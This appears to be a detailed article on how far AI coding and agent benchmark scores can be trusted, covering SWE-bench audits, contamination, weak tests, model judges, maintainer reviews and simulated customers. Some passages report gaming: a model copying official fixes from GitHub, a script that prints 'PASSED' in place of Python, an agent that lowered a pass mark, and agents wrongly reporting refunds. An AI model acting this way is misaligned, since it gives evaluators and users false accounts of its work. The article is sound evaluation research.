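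KernelBench, which tests how well agents write fast programs for graphics chips, broke several of these rules. It left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them, and its random test inputs missed many bugs. The weak inputs alone inflated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. A checklist is good at finding faults like these that affect a whole benchmark, but somebody has to examine the tasks one by one to find out how many are faulty.

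### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

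In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make `pyreverse`, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a working repair without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

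In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One SymPy issue reports that the function `nthroot_mod` misses a solution when one number is divisible by another. The developers fixed that problem and two others in the same set of changes, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

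The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass their tests legitimately, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If a task's tests were so weak that they accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it in all 64 attempts, and the reviewers would never have seen it. An audit that starts from failures can therefore show that a benchmark underrates agents, but it has almost no chance of showing that the benchmark overrates them.

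Reviewers also need a rule for deciding whether the agent or the task is at fault for a failure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has its AI auditor check whether a competent developer who reads only the instructions could reliably produce a passing solution. If so, the agent is at fault, even if it ran out of time because its strategy was inefficient. If passing the tests requires information the agent could not have discovered, the task is at fault, even if the agent's work was also wrong.

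### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. This is a problem of task validity, because the model can succeed without being able to work out the solution. SWE-bench is very exposed to contamination because its tasks and solutions come from public code that many developers use to train models.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and official repair, and it could change its approach after every answer. Another model graded how strongly the answers suggested contamination. When the evidence looked strong, a further model checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the solution in its questions.

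All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description word for word and the exact change to the pattern that checks usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted its comment. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair to Django's login code from a fragment of the issue. The fragment contained most of the answer, since it said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. But GPT-5.2's answer also covered a missing password, which is part of the repair and isn't mentioned in the fragment.

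OpenAI published selected examples rather than a count, and a model that can recite a repair when questioned may not use it in an ordinary attempt. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence that memory affects scores. Narrow tests favour contaminated models because a model that remembers the repair also remembers the function name the tests require. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. Some of these passes may have been good guesses, but there are enough of them to make recent progress on the benchmark hard to interpret.

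OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model could recite a complete repair. An agent can also pass a task by looking up the repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of those passes had depended on copying. Blocking the network cannot remove what a model learned in training, and the paper lists memorisation as a remaining limitation.

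The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new tasks. The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks of its benchmark DeepSWE from scratch. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE. The drop can't all be attributed to contamination, because DeepSWE's solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

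### SWE-bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) reported an audit of 100 random tasks, which drew on analysis by Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task asks for users to be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet its tests always supply an email address. Another task had incorrect tests. The developers of Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix, so an agent had to reproduce the bug to pass.

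OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark in July 2026. This time an automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the AI analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

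Some faults are tiny. The Decoder reports on a task from the Open Library project in which an agent that follows the instructions fails, because the description specifies a single space and the hidden test requires two.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, an agent can score at most 70% from sound tasks, so at least 10 points of the best score came from broken ones. This minimum is about 8 points using the AI agents' count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count.

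An agent can pass a broken task in several ways. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests are too weak, and an incomplete solution may easily pass such tests. When the tests demand an unstated detail, the agent may guess it from the style of the surrounding code, remember it or find it online. A narrow test may reject only some correct solutions, so an agent that happens to choose the developers' approach can pass with a correct solution. The 10 points therefore include both false passes and real successes, and subtracting them from the score would not give the agent's true ability.

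### Do audits find too many failures or too many passes?

In May 2026, Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of test error in SWE-bench Pro. The company drew 30 random tasks and had ten combinations of model and settings attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each edit solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted incorrect work 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat also reported that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. That is the sum of the two figures, so they are apparently shares of all attempts, not the error rates 1 − s and f from the earlier equation. If so, the average pass rate was about 15 points too low.

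Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined only attempts that had passed and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their auditor, an AI agent, splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for one that the attempt's edit might violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the official solution passes it and the edit fails it. A second AI agent then checks that the description requires what the test checks.

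| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share refuted | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |

Datacurve's audit suggests that SWE-bench Pro scores are 15 points too low, while TestJack's suggests that they are 15 points too high. The two results are partly compatible, because TestJack never examines failed attempts and so can only lower a score. TestJack found false passes in 15% of all attempts, compared with Datacurve's 8.5%. Datacurve also found 24% false fails, for which TestJack has no equivalent figure. Correcting the pass rate properly would require checking samples of both passes and failures from the same agent.

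The disagreement about DeepSWE is harder to reconcile. Datacurve found that the tests in DeepSWE, its own benchmark, accepted incorrect work only 0.3% of the time, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which used a language model to rate the quality of tests, kept 110 of the benchmark's 113 tasks. Some of TestJack's cases are clear false passes. In one, the agent had to produce a smaller compressed file, and it cut the end off a valid one. The tests accepted the corrupt file because they compared only the lengths. Other cases are more debatable. One agent's code for assigning values to part of a list failed only when the list was assigned to itself in reverse order. Some engineers would call that a bug, while others would consider it an oversight that no reasonable customer would notice.

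TestJack's cheaper variant, which reuses tests from one attempt on all other attempts at the same task, refuted 64% of the passes on DeepSWE. The full version refuted only half of those same passes. The share of false passes on DeepSWE is probably well above 0.3%, because TestJack's refutations come with tests that anyone can rerun. But the two versions' results differ too much for 43.5% to be a precise estimate. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was promoting its own benchmark.

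Estimates of how many SWE-bench Pro tasks have weak tests vary similarly. OpenAI's AI agents identified weak tests as the main fault in about 30 tasks, and its engineers did so in about 69. TestJack refuted 219 passes with at most two attempts per task, so the tests for at least 110 tasks accepted an edit that TestJack classifies as wrong. Auditors who search for a counterexample find more weak tests than auditors who read the tests and judge whether they look adequate.

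### Repairing the benchmark

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI responded to the criticism of SWE-bench Pro with a repaired version in October 2026. AI agents flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the agents had wrongly claimed that the description gave the solution away. A final review led to changes to another 340 tasks. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642.

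That makes 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, but it doesn't mean that all of them were broken in OpenAI's sense. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. Another 15 repairs reworded instructions without fixing any defect. By contrast, 119 tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions never stated, though most of these needed only a short added sentence.

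The engineers never changed a hidden test to match the instructions. They removed the task if its tests were wrong. To check a repaired instruction, they gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution. They added the repair to the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task involves Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. Vuls has to list the applications on a Mac and use the folder's name when an application's name is unreadable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No agent had passed until the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending. All five systems tested then passed, so their earlier failures were not evidence about their ability.

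Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of tasks on the repaired benchmark. Flaws in the old version apparently caused most of the failures that remained there, but the true share of correct work may be lower than 99.4%, for three reasons. The team used failures by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find tasks that needed repair, and it examined their passes less closely. It removed or repaired only 34 tasks for weak tests, far fewer than one would expect from TestJack's results. The official solutions are also still public.

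### Testing a checkpoint before using it

Evaluators can find many of these faults before any agent attempts the task, by submitting work whose correct verdict they already know.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The official solution | Pass | A broken environment or impossible tests |
| Nothing | Fail | Tests that check nothing, or a task that requires no action |
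| Half of the official solution | Fail | Tests that cover only part of the task |
| A deliberately faulty solution | Fail | Missing test cases |
| A correct solution by somebody who hasn't seen the official one | Pass | Tests that demand unstated details |

The easiest way to check a task's tests is to run them on the official solution, which should pass, and on an empty submission, which should fail. Every task in the repaired SWE-bench Pro meets both conditions. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each task, to prove that the task can be solved. But an official solution always contains the function names its own tests require, so it would have passed the `get_annotation` task. Only an independent solution can expose that fault, and a single one may not reveal it if it happens to resemble the official solution.

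*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) used hidden tests to measure whether solutions to four small Python tasks were correct. To check the tests, Gozel wrote 16 broken programs with faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and mistakes at boundaries. The tests caught 15 of them. The program they missed rearranged the user's list while processing it. One test was meant to catch that, but its list was already in order, so there was nothing to rearrange.

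The tests caught 15 of the 16 wrong programs, but they may catch much less than 94% of agents' mistakes. Even if the 16 programs were a random sample of those mistakes, the tests could be missing up to 30% of them, at 95% confidence, and a sample that the tester invents is not random. The exercise is more useful for finding specific gaps in the tests. Gozel also tried to trace every test to a sentence in the task description and found two that checked for something the description didn't include. One was the ordered-list test, which every program passed, whether it was right or wrong.

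Evaluators can test a checkpoint that reads documents instead of running code by inserting errors into finished work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Everyday Bench* for a benchmark of errands such as comparing products and planning trips, in which a language model judge checks claims against the web pages the agent cites. They altered prices, swapped names and replaced citations. The judge detected 428 of 472 errors (91%) but also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims. It was best at detecting citations to unrelated websites and worst at detecting changed values.

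Evaluators should also try to cheat on the tests. Dan and colleagues wrote a program that did not change the source code but replaced the computer's copy of Python with a script that prints the word "PASSED". It passed because the original SWE-bench Pro ran its tests on the same virtual machine the agent had just used. The repaired version copies the agent's edit to a clean machine and runs the tests there.

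### Deliberately broken graders

Evaluators can also test their quality checks by building a grader they know is bad and seeing whether the checks reject it. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds benchmarks from the company's own code. An AI agent selects past code changes as tasks, and GPT-5.5 scores each attempt from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the change Meta's engineers made. The system accepts a benchmark only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five points and every model's pass rate is between 10% and 85%. Shahidi and colleagues then replaced the grader with five broken ones and ran four Claude models of known relative strength.

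| Broken grader | Pass rates of the four models | Check that rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the edit with the solution to a different task | 0% | Range and ranking |
| Reads only the agent's description of its work | 90–96% | Range |
| Has no official solution for comparison | 90–100% | Range |
| Scores the edit by its length | 54–65% | Ranking |
| Accepts any score of 10 or more | 98–100% | Range |

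The checks rejected all five broken graders, but three of them still ranked the models correctly by average score. A grader that doesn't examine the code can apparently put models in the right order because better models also write better descriptions of their work. A plausible ranking is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is sound. The checks also rejected the real grader in this experiment, because some models were less than five points apart on the 52 tasks. Shahidi and colleagues had to use a looser rule to distinguish the real grader from the broken ones.

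Checks of this type miss faults that affect all models equally. If the instructions leave out a detail that the grader requires, every model's pass rate falls and the ranking stays the same. Repeated failure is a better sign of such faults, and Anthropic treats 100 failed attempts in a row as a warning. In one faulty Terminal-Bench task that Anthropic describes, the instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked one particular location. Results on repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks also suggest that repeated failure is often the task's fault. Of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, 18 had no passes from any agent tested on the old version, and all the leading agents now pass 15. A sudden pass on a task that had looked impossible should also be checked, because the model may have memorized the answer.

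### Moving the pass mark

When a checkpoint gives a score instead of a yes or no, somebody has to choose the pass mark. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, a judge rates several parts of the agent's work from 1 to 5, and the weighted average becomes a percentage. An attempt passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3. Huang and colleagues used other pass marks to recalculate the results of 1,463 attempts by 19 agents.

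| Pass mark | All agents | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

The same work by Claude Opus 5.5 can earn a pass rate of 86% or 12%, depending on the pass mark. Each mark implies a different definition of correct work, so moving it changes the apparent capability and reliability of the same agent. The judge's scores for the same work also vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Near the 85% mark, each one-point interval contains roughly 2.5% of attempts, so about 3% of verdicts would fall on the wrong side of the mark by chance.

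Changing the pass mark affects agents' rankings less than their pass rates. Between pass marks of 75% and 90%, the order of the 19 agents hardly changed, and one of two Claude models was always first or tied for first. Closer comparisons can still reverse. With a pass mark of 75%, GPT-6 Sol passed 71% of tasks at medium reasoning effort and 62% at high effort. With a pass mark of 85%, it passed 29% at medium effort and 39% at high effort. It attempted each of 77 tasks only once at each effort setting, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

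Designers sometimes set the pass mark to get the pass rate they want. In two of Meta's five benchmarks, the best model scored above the permitted range, so the system raised the pass mark from 60 to 75. In another, a weak model scored 0% because the system had called it by an invalid name. The AI agent in charge took this to mean that the model was incapable and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. Shahidi and colleagues later withdrew that version of the benchmark, and the system must now confirm that a model has run before interpreting its score.

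## Expert and model judges against automatic checks

Evaluators can test how well an automatic check matches what people want by having an expert or a language model judge the same attempts and comparing the verdicts. The expert or model can also be wrong, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which verdict is mistaken.

### Four maintainers review agents' patches

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from Epoch AI's evaluation runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.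 Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, using copies of their projects from the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason, and rated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests and asked them to overlook missing new tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. It didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Each maintainer reviewed several patches for the same issue, and there was no sign that this made them stricter.

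The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged into the official code, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of these rejections were probably about final details on which reviewers differ.

### Scaling by the human baseline

METR counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. On that basis, acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. It then divides each rate by the rate that human patches achieved with the same judge. All the human patches pass the tests, so the automatic pass rate stays the same, while the maintainers' acceptance rate is divided by 0.68. This reduces the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply the following averages for the five models:

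automatic tests: 57.6% / 1.00 = 57.6%

maintainers: 22.7% / 0.68 = 33.4%

gap: 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points

This is the earlier correction for errors in a checkpoint, with s set to 0.68 and f to zero. It assumes that all 47 human patches deserved acceptance, that maintainers accept a good AI patch as often as a good human one, and that they never accept a bad patch. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the maintainers recognised some human patches because they had seen them merged, 68% is too high and the scaled figure is too low. If projects have raised their standards since merging those patches, some of them deserved rejection and the scaled figure is too high. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, which becomes 58% after scaling, but if they wrongly accept one bad patch in ten, the true share of good patches is about 51%.

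The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. With 95% confidence, the true acceptance rate for such patches lies between about 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Still, the baseline would have to be as low as 39% for the gap to disappear, so maintainers almost certainly reject many patches that pass the tests.

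The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had basic functional faults. Claude Opus 4 passed more often still, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality,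 and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

A patch that doesn't fix the problem is a false pass on any definition, but one that fixes it in ugly code is a false pass only if the task is to write code that a maintainer would merge. The task in SWE-bench's instructions is to resolve the issue, so passing the ugly patch may have been correct.

METR made only a small check for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for one issue (3.7%). At that rate, counting all failures as rejections lowers the unscaled acceptance rate by less than two percentage points. But the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, in which case counting the valid patches would raise the acceptance rate by about eight points.

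The study's evidence about progress over time is much weaker than its evidence about the size of the gap. Automatic pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than scaled acceptance, but the standard error is 5.5 points. Among the four models that were the best available at release, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the direction reverses.

Even a real difference wouldn't show that quality was falling behind. METR's figures imply that the automatic pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches after scaling, acceptance would have risen by about 12 points a year less than the pass rate, simply because it is a fraction of that rate.

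Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same data, that models' programming ability hasn't improved for over a year. The post leaves out each model in turn and predicts its acceptance rate from the others. A flat line gives a smaller squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129). But five models are too few to support the post's conclusion, because leaving one out can change a fitted slope a great deal, so a flat line may predict better even when there is a real rise.

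### Inability, a poor attempt or an unstated rule

METR leaves open the possibility that the agents could satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't compare people and AI on equal terms. Better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to reading a 60% score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that even a tenfold gap in performance closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months.

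An unmergeable patch could therefore reflect a missing ability, a poor attempt by an agent that usually does better, or a rule that nobody told the agent. The study can't distinguish these because each model made one attempt per task with the same instructions. Three further experiments could:

- Add the project's written conventions to the instructions. If acceptance jumps, unstated rules were the problem, as they partly were in *DMAIC-Bench*.
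- Have maintainers review several attempts at each task. If some are acceptable and others aren't, the agent is capable but unreliable.
- Send the maintainers' comments back to the agent and let it revise. If it still can't produce an acceptable patch after several rounds, a missing ability becomes the likeliest explanation.

Unstated rules probably explain many of the quality rejections. Some conventions are visible in the surrounding code, and a careful programmer would follow them. Others depend on the reviewer, so no agent could reliably meet them. These maintainers rejected about a third even of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

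### An earlier study with a stricter standard

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the libraries' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none could be merged without changes.

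| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong core function | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the four passing patches each needed 26 more minutes of work, about a third of the time a person had needed for the whole task. The tests had apparently checked the core function as intended, and most of the remaining work was on things they weren't designed to check.

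The two studies don't necessarily conflict, even though reviewers accepted none of the four passing patches in August and about 39% of passing patches in March. With only four patches, the true acceptance rate in August could have been as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The standards also differed. All four patches had too few new tests, a fault the March reviewers were told to ignore. The August tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in March. The August reviewers weren't maintainers and didn't grade any human patches, so nobody knows how many human patches would have met their standard.

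METR's March study and OpenAI's audits examined opposite kinds of grading error. The maintainers in METR's study mostly saw patches that had passed, so they could find many false passes but hardly any false fails. OpenAI started its audit of SWE-bench Verified from tasks that a model often failed, where false fails are common. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. The maintainers' reviews alone don't show that agents' true success rate is 24 points below their score, because false fails lower the score.

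### Agreement beyond chance

Before relying on a second judge, evaluators usually measure how often it agrees with the first. The raw agreement rate can be very misleading when most attempts get the same verdict. In the invented example below, two judges each accept 90 of 100 attempts.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 82 | 8 |
| First grader rejects | 8 | 2 |

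They agree on 84 attempts, which sounds good. But if both had accepted 90% of attempts at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had accepted half the attempts, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the measure to larger panels and to scores on a scale.

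*AgentLTL* (2026) reports figures like those in the example from a real evaluation, which compared a fixed rule with a language model judge on whether the records of 1,917 attempts supported the agents' answers. The rule and the judge agreed 77.6% of the time, but the rule approved 20.9% of answers and the judge only 6.4%. At those rates, chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, so kappa is 0.09.

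Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related systems and counted 26 that report no chance-corrected measure of agreement. By the survey's own coding the number is higher, because another five papers report only raw percentages. The sample isn't random, since Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 had no ratings to compare. The 26 also include SWE-bench and τ-bench, which lack a comparison with people's judgments. Their checkpoints are fixed programs that always give the same result for the same input, so a repeatability figure would be worthless. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris", and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

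Caban also estimates that about 80% of the papers use agreement statistics wrongly or not at all. That figure is less certain, because when three language models repeated the classification, their classifications of misuse agreed only moderately with Caban's and with one another.

### When the judges are wrong

A high kappa shows only that judges agree, and they can agree on a wrong grade. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, had three people grade 100 attempts at tasks such as checking the weather or booking appointments. Their kappa was 0.877. Gurram also wrote a program that compared each attempt with what the tools had returned. Its verdict differed from the graders' majority verdict on 18 attempts. The evidence supported the program's verdict in 16 of these and the graders' in none, and the other two were ambiguous. The graders had seen only vague reference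 texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they accepted plausible reports from agents that had never called a tool.

In other cases the model judge is clearly wrong. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers checked whether agents had broken written policies and disagreed on one of 208 items. A language model judge found 38 of the 42 violations they agreed on, but also flagged 121 of the 165 items with no violation. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic grader with people on 120 computer tasks. Programs that inspected the application's final state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language model judge matched it on 95. The judge saw only part of what had happened, and a nearly correct result can look correct on screen.

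A better model doesn't necessarily fix this. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues tested several judges on 140 expert-labelled attempts at web tasks in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). The experts accepted roughly 57% of the attempts. That figure and the pass rates in the last column follow from the published error rates.

| Judge | Incorrect work accepted | Correct work rejected | Kappa | Implied pass rate |
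|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 63% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 36% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 39% |

The researchers' own Universal Verifier gathers the relevant screenshots for each requirement before judging. It agrees best with the experts, but its pass rate is 18 points too low. The worst judge comes closest to the true pass rate because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel. Kappa therefore can't replace separate figures for the two kinds of error. It also varies with the agent's success rate. A judge that passes 10% of failed attempts and fails 10% of correct ones has a kappa of 0.8 when half the attempts are correct, but only 0.43 when 95% are.

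The human labels are also imperfect. On a second set of 106 attempts, kappa between pairs of human graders was only 0.53 to 0.57. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, graders changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it showed a failure they had missed.

Language models may be able to do some of the maintainers' job of catching bad patches that pass the tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stronger tests and a later review of the labels classified 55 of them as wrong. Opus at high effort, the strictest setting, still accepted 45% of these, so an approval is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Across all settings, the models wrongly rejected only 9% of correct patches, so a rejection deserves attention. But for 32 of the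 55 patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so some of the models' apparent misses may again reflect unstated requirements.

### Simulated customers

A language model can also affect the result before grading, as when it plays the customer in τ-bench. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

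They then replaced the simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels from five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. With American participants, the success rate was 45.2%, but the gap between the simulated and human rates at each level averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the agent would probably do better in any new set of runs on a task it had failed five times by bad luck. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%).

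Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, giving more details at the start and rarely showing frustration. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent really does succeed more often with such customers, so even a perfect check would give a score too high for real ones.

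The people also judged whether the agent had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. These percentages imply that the customers' judgments differed from the checkpoint's results in almost half of all conversations, even though the overall success rates were similar, at about 64% by the checkpoint and 68% by the customers. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly reports a refund. But they can notice when an agent follows the rules and still doesn't give them what they needed.

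### Do losses of validity multiply?

Caban combines the problems with tasks, simulated users and graders in one formula:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is the grader's agreement with an independent reference, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation 20% and the grader 25%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). If the product of the three is 0.5 or less, Caban advises against using the benchmark for important decisions without separate validation.

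The formula is a reasonable warning that small problems can add up to a large one. If each stage adds independent random noise to the one before, correlations with the truth do multiply. But Caban presents the bound as a conceptual model, not a theorem, and it doesn't hold for pass rates because errors can cancel. Suppose an agent would succeed with 60% of real customers, and easy simulated customers raise this to 70%. If the grader then rejects one in seven correct attempts and accepts no incorrect ones, the pass rate is exactly 60%. This is the right score, even though flaws in both the simulation and the grader put the product below 1. Similarly, the WebVoyager judge with the higher kappa gave the less accurate pass rate.

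A score that is right only because errors cancel doesn't make a benchmark sound, since the errors would no longer cancel with a stronger agent or a different customer. Because errors can cancel, the product can't bound the error in a particular score. Caban argues that biases shared between the stages can push true validity below the product, but opposite biases can push it above.

The inputs are also hard to compare. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a V₁ of 0.62, based on the do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks, a different set. V₂ comes from the average gap between simulated and real users. V₃ should be an agreement statistic such as kappa, which changes with the agent's success rate even if the grader stays the same. Caban leaves V₃ undefined for fixed programs such as SWE-bench's tests, so the product can't be calculated for the benchmarks behind most of the pass rates discussed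 here. Even where it can, a value of 0.42 doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low.

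## What recorded runs show about passes and failures

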